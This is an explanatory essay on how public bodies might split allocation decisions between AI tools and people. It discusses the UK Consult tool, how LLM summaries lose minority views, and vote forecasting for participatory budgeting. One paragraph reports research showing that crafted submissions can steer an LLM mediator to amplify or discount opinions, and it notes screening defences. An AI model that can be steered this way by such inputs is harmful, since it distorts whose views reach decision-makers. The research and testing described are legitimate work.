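# Dividing public allocation decisions between AI analysis and human judgment

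## What a public allocation decision consists of

An allocation decision is a public body's decision about who receives a limited good, such as money, care, housing or an organ. It is needed when more people qualify than the budget or available space can serve. Governments have long made these decisions using application forms, points and waiting lists, and they now also use computer programs that predict, rank and write. In *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on these programs. They started with 1,070 papers on fields such as health care, organ transplants, homelessness, disaster relief and welfare, kept 75, and found that researchers in different fields had little contact with each other.

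A public allocation decision involves several quite different tasks, so it is hard to give a single answer on whether a government should use AI for it. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) split 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts into 2.7 million tasks and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. Differences between tasks within the same job accounted for 65.3 per cent of the variation in those estimates, while profession and grade together accounted for 4 per cent. The estimates are based on job adverts rather than observation of the work, but they suggest that it is better to decide where to use AI by task than by job title.

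### Seven tasks in one repair fund

Suppose a city has money to repair 100 homes, and 500 households apply. The city then has seven things to do.

1. Setting criteria and weights: the council settles which considerations count (damage to the home, low income, time on the waiting list) and how much each counts against the others.
2. Gathering evidence: surveyors inspect the roofs, and clerks check incomes and application dates.
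3. Organising reasons: staff sort what applicants, neighbours and surveyors have written into arguments that a busy committee can read.
4. Scoring or ranking: each application gets a score, meaning a number used to rank or flag it.
5. Deciding: someone with the authority to do so commits the money to 100 households and refuses 400.
6. Giving reasons: each household gets a statement of reasons, an account of the facts and rules that produced its result.
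7. Hearing appeals and auditing results: someone reconsiders disputed refusals, and someone checks the whole list for errors and for disparities, which are differences between groups in how often they are selected, refused or wrongly treated.

Scoring and deciding are separate steps, but they are easily confused. If the 100 highest scores win automatically, whoever wrote the scoring rules has in effect made the decision. But decision-makers can also ignore the scores and allocate the money differently. For *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, Kapiriri and Martin (2006) interviewed 70 managers, doctors and nurses at a 1,500-bed public hospital in Uganda. The hospital had a formula for sharing out its budget by beds, emergencies and patient load. Staff in paediatrics, who said they received almost 40 per cent of the emergencies, thought that managers did not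 follow the formula and that departments with persistent, vocal heads did better. This complaint came from people who had lost out, but some who had gained described applying pressure until they got what they wanted.

### Three kinds of system

A rule-based formula does arithmetic that people have written down beforehand. The city might give each home a damage rating and a hardship rating from 0 to 10, and then compute:

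score = 5 × damage + 3 × hardship + 2 × years waiting

A house on Mill Street with damage 8, hardship 4 and one year of waiting scores 54. A house on Quay Street with damage 5, hardship 4 and nine years of waiting scores 55 and goes ahead of it. Anyone can check this by hand and see what would change the result.

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from patterns in past data. The city would give the model records of several thousand houses (age, roof type, last repair, whether the roof failed within two years), and the model's internal numbers would be adjusted until its estimates fitted those records. For a new house, it would then produce a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance of failure by next winter. Nobody wrote the rule behind that estimate, and it may be hard to state in words if many factors interact.

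A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can summarise, classify and write. It could read 500 application letters, pull out the dates and defects, group the arguments and draft the replies. It could also take all 500 files and pick 100 winners, but then the ranking would rest on weights the city had never written down, and any explanation the LLM wrote afterwards might not describe how the ranking was produced.

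| Task | Rule-based formula | Predictive model | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria and weights | Takes the weights as given | Shows what past decisions rewarded | Summarises residents' views on what should count |
| Gathering evidence | Tests eligibility against records | Estimates which roofs will fail | Extracts facts from letters and survey reports |
| Organising reasons | No use | Little use | Groups and condenses arguments |
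| Scoring or ranking | Adds up points | Supplies a risk score, alone or inside a formula | Grades files against written criteria |
| Deciding | The top 100 scores win, if the city allows it | A risk above a set level triggers an award | Approves or refuses from the text of the file |
| Giving reasons | Lists the points for each criterion | Gives a probability, with reasons hard to extract | Drafts the letter |
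| Appeals and audits | Recalculates after a correction | Flags unusual refusals | Summarises appeal files |

A city could also combine these systems, using an LLM to extract facts from the survey reports, a predictive model to estimate the risk of failure from those facts, and a formula to weigh that risk against income and waiting time. If the LLM misread a report, the error would carry through to the final score, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

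### Questions of fact and questions of value

Which roof will fail first is a factual question. The city can check a prediction by waiting to see what happens, and if a model predicts better than the surveyors, the city has a clear reason to use it. Whether need should outrank waiting time is a value question, and no amount of data about roofs can show how much weight each should get. In the formula above, cutting the weight on waiting from 2 to 1 gives Mill Street 53 points and Quay Street 46, which reverses their order.

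Better information does not resolve this second kind of disagreement. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, points out that people disagree about how much priority to give the worst off and whether many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones. On health care, *From General Principles to Procedural Values* reports wide agreement that people in greater need deserve some priority even when this reduces total health, but little agreement on how much.

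In practice, value questions turn up inside tasks that look technical. Suppose the city trains its model on emergency call-outs, because those are the records it has. The model will then learn to predict who telephones the city, and will underrate a failing roof over a household that never calls. By choosing what to predict, the city has also chosen what counts as need. Setting the threshold for sending a crew involves values too. A low threshold sends crews to some roofs that are in good condition, while a high one leaves some families under bad roofs, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse, and for whom. Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* argues more generally that choosing among competing measures of an algorithm's fairness means choosing between values, so the choice is political.

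Ranking applicants by score can have unintended effects even when everyone accepts the score. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) shows that gaps between groups in the likelihood of receiving a resource can grow arbitrarily large as the resource becomes scarcer. Suppose the repair fund receives 250 applications from each of two districts, and scores in both follow bell curves of the same width, but the east's average is higher by only 0.3 of a standard deviation. If the city can repair 250 homes, about 140 go to the east and 110 to the west. With the same scoring rule but money for only 100, the split is roughly 60 to 40. With money for 10, an eastern household is about twice as likely to win as a western one. The ratio keeps rising as the fund shrinks because the cut-off rises, and the east's advantage is greater among higher scores. Passing an audit in a well-funded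 year is therefore little evidence that the programme would pass in a year with less money.

### Reasons for keeping a task human

Four reasons for leaving a task with a person come up most readily in a case like the repair fund.

Legal authority is the simplest part. A statute or city ordinance gives a council or a named officer the power to spend the money, and that council or officer answers for the result. What the law requires of them varies a good deal between countries.

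A decision can be lawful and accurate but still lack democratic legitimacy if whoever made it had no good claim to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that the large literature on the fairness of automated decisions has mostly neglected what entitles the people who control the systems to decide at all. Residents can vote out a council that sets a weight they dislike, but they can't vote out a software supplier. *Who decides who goes first* argues that, in health care, giving a particular actor the power to set the criteria can itself strengthen or weaken the conditions for a fair decision.

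An allocation decision also involves checking the results and handling exceptions. One of the 500 homes will turn out to house two families, or to be due for demolition in the spring, and the form will have no place to record it. The case for giving this work to people depends on their catching the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes that doubtful.

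The fourth part of an allocation decision is negotiation. A landlord may agree to pay half the cost, or two districts may settle for a split that neither would have proposed. These bargains bind people partly because they made them with other people.

Ledingham and colleagues use a longer list of ten reasons why work still needs a person. They reconstructed 80 Civil Service teams from job adverts and had an LLM cut one post from each team, mark the tasks that AI could take over, and regroup the rest. They then asked the LLM to fill the staff's spare hours with such work and tag each addition with exactly one reason. The reasons were accountability or legal authority, physical presence, trust and relationships, judgement on contested values, verification and exception handling, tacit or contextual knowledge, ethics and duty of care, democratic or political legitimacy, creativity, and coordination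 or negotiation.

The LLM proposed 541 additions. It tagged 39 per cent of them as verification and exceptions, 15 per cent as relationships, 13 per cent as coordination or negotiation, and 12 per cent as accountability or legal authority. These shares do not measure what people are needed for, because the researchers supplied the categories, one model applied them to its own proposals in a single run, and the researchers call the redesign unvalidated. Their account of the remaining additions does not mention democratic legitimacy, probably because the exercise dealt with staff posts, and staff do not usually set priorities.

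A separate model estimated that current AI could already do around half of the new checking tasks, and the researchers suggest that such work may itself become a candidate for automation. For the repair fund, this means that the ten reasons are likely to last for different lengths of time. People have reason to do the checking only while they do it better than the machine, or at least make different mistakes. The case for an elected council setting the weights does not depend on anyone's accuracy, so a better model would not change it.

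### Accountability for reasonableness

If people disagree about the weights and no fact can settle the matter, the city needs another way to reach a decision that the 400 refused households have reason to accept. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on this problem in health care, where insurers and public agencies must refuse some treatments. They proposed a test of fair rationing called accountability for reasonableness, which *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces to a 1997 article. The test covers how decisions are made and does not specify which principles should guide them. Daniels notes that several countries had first set up national commissions to state principles for rationing, and that critics found those principles too general to use.

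The test relies on the difference between a right decision and a legitimate one. A person who believes a defendant is guilty can still accept an acquittal after a fair trial. Similarly, a family on Mill Street might think the weight given to waiting time is wrong but still accept the refusal, provided that the city reached it properly. The test has four conditions, which for the repair fund are roughly as follows.

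- Relevance: the city decides on reasons that fair-minded people could agree bear on the purpose of the fund. Damage and hardship pass. A postcode might predict roof failure quite well, and residents could still reject it as a reason for refusing someone.
- Publicity: the city publishes the weights and the grounds for them. Sabin, in *Accountability for Reasonableness in Tanzania* (2007), adds that this takes active outreach, and that answering people who ask is not enough.
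- Appeal and revision: a household can show that the surveyor missed a rotten beam, and residents can argue that the weight on waiting is wrong. The city must be able to change both the single result and the rule.
- Enforcement: someone, perhaps the city auditor, has the power to make sure that the other three conditions hold.

All of these conditions bear on the choice between a formula, a predictive model and an LLM. Publishing a formula is almost enough to meet the publicity condition. A predictive model makes it harder for the city to explain its reasons, and an unrecorded ranking by an LLM may leave no reasons to publish. But a formula fixes the weights before the first case arrives, while Daniels does not ask decision-makers to settle every principle in advance and expects them to work out their reasons over time as they face real cases. A city that uses a formula therefore has to treat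 it as a draft and reconsider it when appeals expose something the council had not considered.

The framework has become the usual standard in its field. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* found that 12 of 16 evaluations of priority setting used it. These evaluations often find practice far from the ideal. Reeleder, Martin and colleagues (2005), in *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say*, surveyed the heads of Ontario's 160 hospitals and got 86 replies. Three quarters rated their own hospital well on relevance, about 56 per cent did so on publicity and on appeals, and only 39.5 per cent on enforcement. Because the chief executives were rating their own hospitals, the true figures may be lower. At the Ugandan hospital, Kapiriri and Martin found that managers announced decisions without the reasons and offered no formal way to challenge them.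 Neither study involved AI, but a city that adds AI to a process with these gaps will have to close them as well as the new ones AI creates.

The four conditions have limits. Daniels and Sabin (2008) say in *Accountability for reasonableness* that wider demands of justice constrain the outcome, so a discriminatory decision stays wrong however openly a city reached it. The bioethicist Annette Rid points out that Daniels' wider theory of justice and health gives little practical guidance on allocating especially scarce resources, and that the fair process is his solution to this problem. Much therefore depends on the process, but for the repair fund the four conditions leave open how many residents should sit on the panel and what happens when fair-minded people split evenly over waiting time. Wong nonetheless recommends the framework for choosing between measures of algorithmic fairness, because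 that choice has the same structure as a rationing dispute. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* raises a harder problem for publicity. It argues that disclosing how an algorithm works, or telling people what would have changed their result, can leave the public dependent on experts and officials. Even if a city published all of its model's code, most of the 400 refused households would be no better able to challenge the model.

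### Three answers

Proposals for dividing the seven tasks differ mainly over scoring, deciding, and what a person adds between the two. One is that AI should gather, sort and score, while an accountable person makes each award and refusal. Another is that human review, a person's examination of the output before it takes effect, is too weak a safeguard to rely on, so protection has to come from the system's design, outside checks, or not using the system. The last is that machines may decide routine cases and pass on the rest through deferral, in which the system hands a case to a person when it is too uncertain to recommend anything.

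## Sorting public comments and keeping minority views

An LLM that only organises the reasons in the public's letters can still affect which repairs the council funds. The task seems like one of the safer parts of the repair fund to hand to an LLM, because it allocates no repairs and anyone can check the sorting against the letters on file. But a councillor who faces 2,000 letters will probably read only the summary. If the summary omits a reason, the council will decide without it and may never learn that someone raised it.

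The UK government's Incubator for AI, an in-house team of engineers, has built a tool called Consult to analyse public consultations, in which a public body asks anyone interested to comment on a proposal. The government has published tests of the tool. The first tests concerned regulation, not spending. One dealt with Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and another with the oversight of water companies in England and Wales. Officials running a repair fund would have the same task of identifying the reasons people gave in free-text answers to set questions, and which answers contain each reason. But people commenting on a budget may have money at stake, so they have more to gain from wording a comment to influence the tool.

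### How Consult works

Officials who analyse a consultation by hand usually read some of the responses, list the themes, then read every response and tag it with the themes it mentions. The Consult tool keeps this order but has an LLM produce the first version of both the list and the tags. *Consult*, a 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the prompts in order. The process has four steps, including the officials' part.

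1. The LLM proposes themes. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each batch. Further prompts merge similar themes into one much shorter list and reword them so that no theme implies support or opposition. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
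2. Officials edit the themes. They can merge, split, rename, add or remove them before the tagging begins.
3. The LLM assigns responses to themes. Each response can receive several themes or none, and the LLM records a reason for its choice.
4. Officials check the result. A screen shows a response beside its themes, and the official ticks or unticks boxes.

The record names GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models may do better than the early results below.

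A rare view is especially likely to be lost when the LLM merges themes. Suppose three people out of 2,000 write that the repair fund's form requires a landlord's signature and that their landlords refuse to sign. The LLM may well list this as a theme in the batches where it appears, then merge it into a broader theme such as "difficulty applying" when it shortens the list. Officials who see only the short list could not tell that the original theme existed.

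The Scottish test suggests that this does happen. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials often tagged a response as "Other" because it gave a relevant reason missing from the list. When they checked, they found that the LLM's original long list had covered most of these reasons. Some of the losses may have come from the officials' own editing, which they found exhausting. Four of them worked through several rounds of changes with an AI engineer, and each round was as hard as the last. They feared that the list had to be perfect because they could not change it after signing it off.

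The officials' editing was also clearly useful. The LLM had grouped all "protected characteristics" (attributes such as age and disability that UK equality law covers) into one theme. The officials gave each its own theme because they knew what decisions the analysis had to inform.

According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, as it stood in September 2026, the team was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider release in 2027.

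### Precision, recall and F1

The main measure in the Consult tests is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a resident writes that elderly people should get repairs first, that damp is making her children ill, and that the city should explain its refusals. An official tags the letter with all three themes, while the tool tags it with only the first two.

Precision is the share of the tool's tags that are right. Here it is 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the right tags that the tool found, which is 2 out of 3, or 0.67. F1 is then:

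F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67 = 0.8

A low value on either measure lowers F1, so a tool can't score high by tagging every letter with every theme or by tagging only the few letters that are easy to classify.

In Scotland, Consult analysed about 2,000 responses to six open questions. Six officials divided the responses between them and corrected its tags. Makinson and colleagues calculated F1 for each response, treating the officials' final tags as correct, and got an average of 0.76. The officials changed nothing in 60 per cent of responses. Their median time per response was 23 seconds, but they spent longer on longer answers, which is some evidence that they were reading the responses and not just approving the tags. Responses that took under five seconds averaged 12 words, while those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and about one correction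 each.

The score may still be inflated, because the officials saw Consult's tags before choosing their own. An official who approved everything unread would have given the tool a perfect F1, so any automation bias would have raised the result. An earlier test described in DSIT's record seems less exposed to this bias. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser's labels counted as correct. The LLM matched the senior adviser's themes 62 per cent of the time, against 70 to 73 per cent for the two advisers. The two advisers also made procedural mistakes on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place, while the LLM made none.

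There is also no settled right answer to compare with. The two advisers agreed on only 62 per cent of responses. Makinson and colleagues cite another evaluation in which the F1 between two reviewers was 0.81. A score of 0.76 may therefore be close to what a second official would get, although the two scores come from different consultations.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of the water industry, gave Consult a much larger test. Its call for evidence ran from 27 February to 23 April 2025 and drew over 50,000 responses, according to its *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence*. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 against one group of human reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. This could happen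 if each group had its own quirks and the LLM stayed close to the reading they shared. That would help it agree with people on ordinary responses, but it is less clear that it would help with unusual ones.

The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking it, or 1.6 seconds per response. Checking all 50,000 at the Scottish pace of 23 seconds each would have taken about 320 hours, so the experts can't have checked every response in the same way. The government had announced this change in advance. In Scotland, officials had read every response because it was the first live use, but the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* said that major consultations would soon go ahead without this. Officials would instead review the themes and search the tagged responses on a dashboard. The change saved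 time, but it considerably reduced the checking that had caught Consult's mistakes in Scotland.

### How a good score can hide a lost view

Suppose officials would apply 6,000 theme labels across a consultation, and the tool gets 4,800 of them right, a recall of 80 per cent. Suppose those 4,800 include all 20 labels for one rare theme, such as the landlord's signature. If the tool missed those 20 and nothing else changed, one group's entire argument would disappear, but recall would fall only to 79.67 per cent. If precision had also been 80 per cent, F1 would fall from 0.800 to 0.798. Averaging response by response, as the Incubator does, changes the figures slightly, but 20 responses would still be a tiny part of the average.

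The Scottish figures show a milder version of this. Makinson and colleagues published the counts for one question with ten themes, identified only by letter, and how often officials added or removed each theme. Readers can use these figures to calculate the recall for each theme.

| Theme | Labels from Consult | Labels after officials' review | Labels in both | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | 234 | 94% |
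| B | 277 | 329 | 259 | 79% |
| I | 16 | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| H | 11 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| J | 6 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All ten themes | 960 | 1,028 | 812 | 79% |

Consult's recall for the question as a whole was 79 per cent, but it found only half the mentions of theme J, the rarest. A reader who saw only the overall figure would not know this. Consult did well on theme H, which was almost as rare, so rarity alone does not explain the misses. With numbers this small, a few letters make a large difference.

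Makinson and colleagues compared the order of the themes by frequency and found that the differences between Consult and the officials had little effect on it. On this question, no theme moved by more than one place. Theme J lost half its mentions in the corrections, but its rank didn't change because it was already last. Ranking is a weak measure at the bottom of the list, where a theme can lose nearly all its mentions without changing place. It can also hide a change at the top, where Consult put A first and B second and the officials' corrections reversed them.

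Neither measure works well for themes missing from the list. Across the consultation, Consult used the "Other" label 47 times and the officials used it 793 times. Officials sometimes used "Other" for general negative comments, or by mistake when they had overlooked an existing theme, so not every use marked a reason missing from the list. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they removed Consult's label "No reason given", which means Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when they had given one.

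### What LLM summaries leave out

Consult tags responses one at a time, so a reader can count the tags and trace each one back to a letter. A city could instead give an LLM all the letters and ask for a one-page prose summary. Several studies have tested these summaries, and they mostly find that less common views are represented less well.

The broadest comparison is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested 18 models. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed their lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country. Each model then summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question, and a separate judging model scored how well the summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

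All 18 models represented the self-declared minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The tariff gap is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst models in the study's main comparison, which was about 0.07.

People may be wrong about whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used an algorithm to find opinions whose content was unlike the others. They marked the most unusual tenth within each group of opinions that took the same side or covered the same topic. These opinions also scored lower in most models, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority group does not explain the result.

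The two methods found largely different people. One person wrote that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. They considered themselves in the minority, but many others had written much the same. Another person used AI to help ferment kombucha, which was an unusual answer, but did not think of it as a minority view. A summary could reasonably leave out the kombucha answer, so a low score does not always mean that the model dropped something the decision-maker needed.

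Some of the gap could also come from the judging model, if it is worse at recognising unusual opinions. The researchers trained it on human ratings, and it agreed with people far better than general-purpose LLMs did, but the correlation was only about 0.48. Every model did worse on self-declared minority views, which is good reason to test for the problem, but 0.08 is not a reliable estimate of how much a city would lose.

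A letter's place in the pile can also affect how well a summary represents it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five LLMs summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. For each of the 1,242 speeches, they asked another model to reconstruct the speaker's position from the summary alone, then measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. A speaker's score fell if the summary omitted them or credited their argument to someone else. Human annotators judged 96 per cent of a sample of the extractions accurate.

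The models tended to represent speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two small models left out many of them, while GPT-5 had the weakest order effect. The opinion-summary study found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because its participants wrote short comments rather than parliamentary speeches. Representation was also worse for speakers of languages other than English and for members of some parties, and better for left-of-centre groups. The language result is less certain because it persisted when the models worked from official English translations, which may have lost some of the meaning.

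Cunningham and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting the order effect. Telling the model to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect. The order effect shrank considerably when the model summarised each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combined the results. This did not remove the differences between languages and parties. A city therefore has some reason to prefer tools that handle each letter separately, as Consult does when it assigns themes, to asking a model to summarise all the letters at once.

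### Manufactured consensus in Canada

The studies above used summaries that researchers had generated for a test, but Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined summaries that a government had published. Canada had asked the public about its national AI strategy and received over 64,600 answers from 11,383 people. Officials used several LLMs to classify the answers, with human review at several stages, and used the results to write the report. Mahajan compared the official six-sentence summaries on education and public trust with about 2,500 and 2,750 of the original responses, respectively. He calls a summary "manufactured consensus" when it appears to show broad agreement because it omits dissenting views.

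Mahajan's main measure is a coverage score. Software converts each response and each summary sentence into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A response's score is its similarity to the closest summary sentence. Mahajan counts a participant as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this rule, the summaries excluded 16.9 per cent of participants on education and 15.3 per cent on trust.

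Those two percentages mean little on their own, because about 16 per cent of values on any bell curve lie more than one standard deviation below the average. A rule of this kind would flag roughly that share of people whatever the summary contained. Which people it flagged is more informative. Mahajan sorted the responses into clusters by meaning and found exclusion rates of 33 to 88 per cent in clusters that rejected AI or distrusted those overseeing it, compared with zero in the clusters about workforce skills and building public trust.

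Even this pattern is less consistent than the paper suggests. A cluster of sceptics about AI in education had an exclusion rate of only 0.7 per cent, while one that wanted trust through transparency and regulation had a rate of 50.2 per cent. Dissent seems to be only part of the explanation. Short responses also scored lower, and assertively worded ones scored slightly higher.

Mahajan also reports that both official summaries scored 8 to 9 per cent worse on average coverage than six responses drawn at random. But real responses share everyday wording with other responses, which probably raises their scores on a measure of similarity, and Mahajan accepts that six random quotations would not make a usable policy document. He also found that only 13 to 18 per cent of the key phrases in the responses appeared in the summaries, and calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression. That seems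 too strong, because each summary yielded 30 key phrases and each set of responses more than 2,200, so most had to be left out.

Mahajan treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions concerns about job displacement, the score may be modest even though the summary kept the point. The study also can't show that the LLMs caused the losses, because people reviewed the classifications and there was no human-only summary of the same responses for comparison. It does show where an official should look first. On education, for example, the summary included the case for workforce skills but left out the opposing criticism of educational technology.

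All of this assumes that people write honestly. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied attempts to manipulate AI mediation, in which a model drafts a statement that a group might accept. Using data from a UK deliberation experiment, he found that participants could write submissions that led the model to amplify some opinions or discount others. The results varied with the balance of opinion and the style of argument. He also tested defences, including screening for such submissions before the model drafts anything. Applicants to a repair fund would have a motive to try this, so a city should include deliberate manipulation in its tests.

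### Ways to keep rare views

A tool can search for rare themes separately, so that common ones do not take every place on a short list. The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for data science and AI, built a second consultation tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool, which uses several LLMs to extract both main themes and rare ones, labelled "golden insights". According to Highways Magazine, it found about 75 per cent of the themes that people found, before human corrections. That figure is for themes in general and does not show how many of the rare ones it caught. A direct test would be to plant an invented reason in five letters out of 2,000 and check whether it appears on the list. This would take little extra work, because the Incubator already tests Consult on artificial responses with known themes.

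The Incubator for AI, which develops Consult, has moved the same way. In a later version of the process, officials choose from the long list of themes before tagging begins. This should help with the merging problem, but it gives officials more to read at the stage the Scottish team found hardest, and tired officials may merge some of the themes that the LLM would otherwise have merged.

Linking every claim in a summary to the responses behind it protects well against invented or exaggerated claims. A councillor who reads that "residents want elderly people to come first" can open the 40 letters and check whether they support the claim. The links are much less useful for catching omissions, because a missing claim has no link to click. In the Canadian case, about 77 to 83 per cent of the summaries' key phrases could be traced to the responses, so this kind of check would have found few problems.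 Catching omissions also requires links from each letter to the claim that covers it, and a list of the letters that no claim covers. Mahajan has built an open-source tool that does this and can also give participants a page where they can check whether the summary reflected their own submission. His study covered only summaries that were already published, so it is not yet known whether officials write better ones with the tool.

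A city could also publish the long list of themes, with a note on each one that officials merged or dropped, and the number of responses that ended up with no theme. It should not rely on the LLM to identify its own gaps, since Consult so rarely used "Other" in Scotland. Publishing the dropped themes takes little work, and it lets the three tenants with the signature problem see that their point is missing while they can still object. However, it only helps people who check the list, and many won't.

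Reading a random sample of the original responses is a poor way to find rare points. If 20 of 50,000 responses raise a point, a random sample of 500 has only an 18 per cent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 per cent chance, officials would need to read about 7,000 responses, which would take about 44 hours at the Scottish pace. Random sampling is still useful for estimating how often the tool makes ordinary mistakes.

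To find rare views, officials would do better to read the responses where the tool is likely to miss them. These include responses that Consult marked "No reason given", many of which the Scottish officials moved to "Other", and very short responses, which scored lower in Canada. Computer Weekly quotes a warning in the evaluation of the Department for Transport's tool that an LLM may do worse on responses in poor English or slang, so those deserve extra reading too. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes a check for lower accuracy among people with certain protected characteristics. It also describes a blind test, which compared the tool with analysis that people had already done, and a live test, in which reviewers corrected the tool's output. A city should make at least part of its sample blind, with officials writing down their own themes before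 they see the tool's, because they may otherwise simply accept its list.

### Keeping a view and deciding how much it counts

Preserving a rare view means that the people who decide can see it, in a form its author would recognise, along with roughly how many others raised it. These remedies don't determine how much the view should influence the result. That is a separate decision, and the council could reasonably reject a view it has preserved.

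The number of letters making a point is often a bad guide to how much weight it deserves. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so 300 letters in favour of counting waiting time do not show that most residents want it. The number matters even less when a letter reports a fact. If one tenant points out that the form shuts out anyone whose landlord refuses to sign, the city can check the claim. If it is true, the rule has a fault, however few people noticed. Under accountability for reasonableness, the test is whether a reason is relevant to the purpose of the fund, and a reason with one supporter can pass. The Incubator describes theme rankings as "the key driver of policy recommendations". That may be a fair account of how departments work, but a department that follows the ranking closely will tend to overlook letters like the tenant's.

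The counts also depend on how officials edit the list of themes. Suppose 40 letters mention damp, 30 mention leaking roofs and 20 mention broken windows, while 60 mention waiting time. As separate themes, the three housing problems each rank below waiting time. If an official merges them into "poor condition of homes", the new theme has up to 90 letters and can rank first. Officials can therefore change which concern the council sees at the top, even if the LLM tagged every letter correctly.

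Decisions about whom to read closely have a similar effect. The Water Commission's team manually reviewed stakeholders' responses in detail, alongside the AI sorting of the full set. This may well have been sensible, since an organisation's submission can be long and technical, but it gave some contributors more human attention than others. Covering every cluster equally would not avoid the issue, because a six-sentence summary would then give a view held by 20 people as much room as one held by 500. Whichever rule the council chooses, it should do so openly and publish its reasons, as it would for the weights in the repair formula.

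## Helping residents deliberate and vote on a budget

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects for a share of the public budget and vote on which ones to fund. This gives them part of the decision, whereas a council that only consults residents still decides how far to follow them. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, trace the practice to Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, where early studies found that it moved money towards poorer districts and basic services. Cities in Europe, North America and Africa later adopted it, often with smaller budgets.

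*Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes three phases. First, residents submit ideas and experts estimate the costs. Organisers then remove unworkable or duplicate proposals and cut the rest to a shortlist. Finally, residents vote. In one round, Cambridge, Massachusetts, received over 1,300 proposals and spent months reducing them to 20.

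An LLM can merge similar proposals, which may change who wins. If two streets each propose a playground, the proposals may split the vote and both lose. A merged proposal might win, but the playground could be too far from one of the streets. Merging can also hide an unusual idea inside a common one, as it did with rare themes in consultations. A model can shortlist proposals, or present the arguments for each one to voters who don't have time to read every proposal. Counting the votes doesn't require AI, but the city has to choose a rule for turning them into a list of funded projects.

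### Predicting which projects will be popular

Zambrano and colleagues tested whether software could help with shortlisting by forecasting votes. The software uses each project's name, category, district and estimated cost, a written description where one was available, and the vote counts from the city's previous round. It uses no information about individual voters. It estimates how many votes each project will get and ranks the projects by that number alone, so need, variety and the spread of projects across districts count only if they affect the vote.

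The researchers tested LLMs on past elections in Toulouse, Wroclaw and Warsaw. Asking an LLM to pick the most popular projects worked little better than chance, and giving it the previous winners made the results worse. Asking it to estimate the votes for one project at a time, and showing it how projects had done in the previous round, worked better. In most of the elections, the best results came from showing it only the previous projects most similar to the one it was estimating.

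They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when every pair of projects is in the wrong order, to 1, when every pair is in the right order. The best method for each election scored between 0.39 and 0.56. Ignoring ties, that is equivalent to ordering 70 to 78 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the best combination of model and prompt varied between elections, and a city would have to choose one before seeing the votes.

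A ranking of this quality is useful for a rough sort but not good enough for a short list. Toulouse put 183 projects to the vote in 2024 and funded 72. A short list based on a perfect forecast would still have needed 84 projects to include every winner, because Toulouse's rule skips projects that no longer fit the budget and funds cheaper ones further down. Zambrano and colleagues report that short lists based on the LLM rankings would have needed between 140 and 164. These figures may not measure quite what the text describes, because the paper gives about 131 for random rankings, whereas if the projects were simply shuffled, the last of the 72 winners would come about 181st on average. Still, with at least a fifth of pairs in the wrong order, a short list would probably miss some winners.

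### Why a shortlist is already a decision

A project that misses the shortlist can't win, however many people would have voted for it. The people who draw up the shortlist therefore reject most proposals, about 98 per cent of them in Cambridge. Using software only to decide which proposals staff examine first would lessen this problem, but if staff run out of time, the proposals at the bottom of the queue are still rejected.

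Ranking by predicted votes also favours whatever was popular before. Zambrano and colleagues point out that a project the city has already funded would score well, although there is no reason to fund it again. Proposers would have an obvious motive to copy the wording of past winners, but the researchers did not test whether this could raise their scores.

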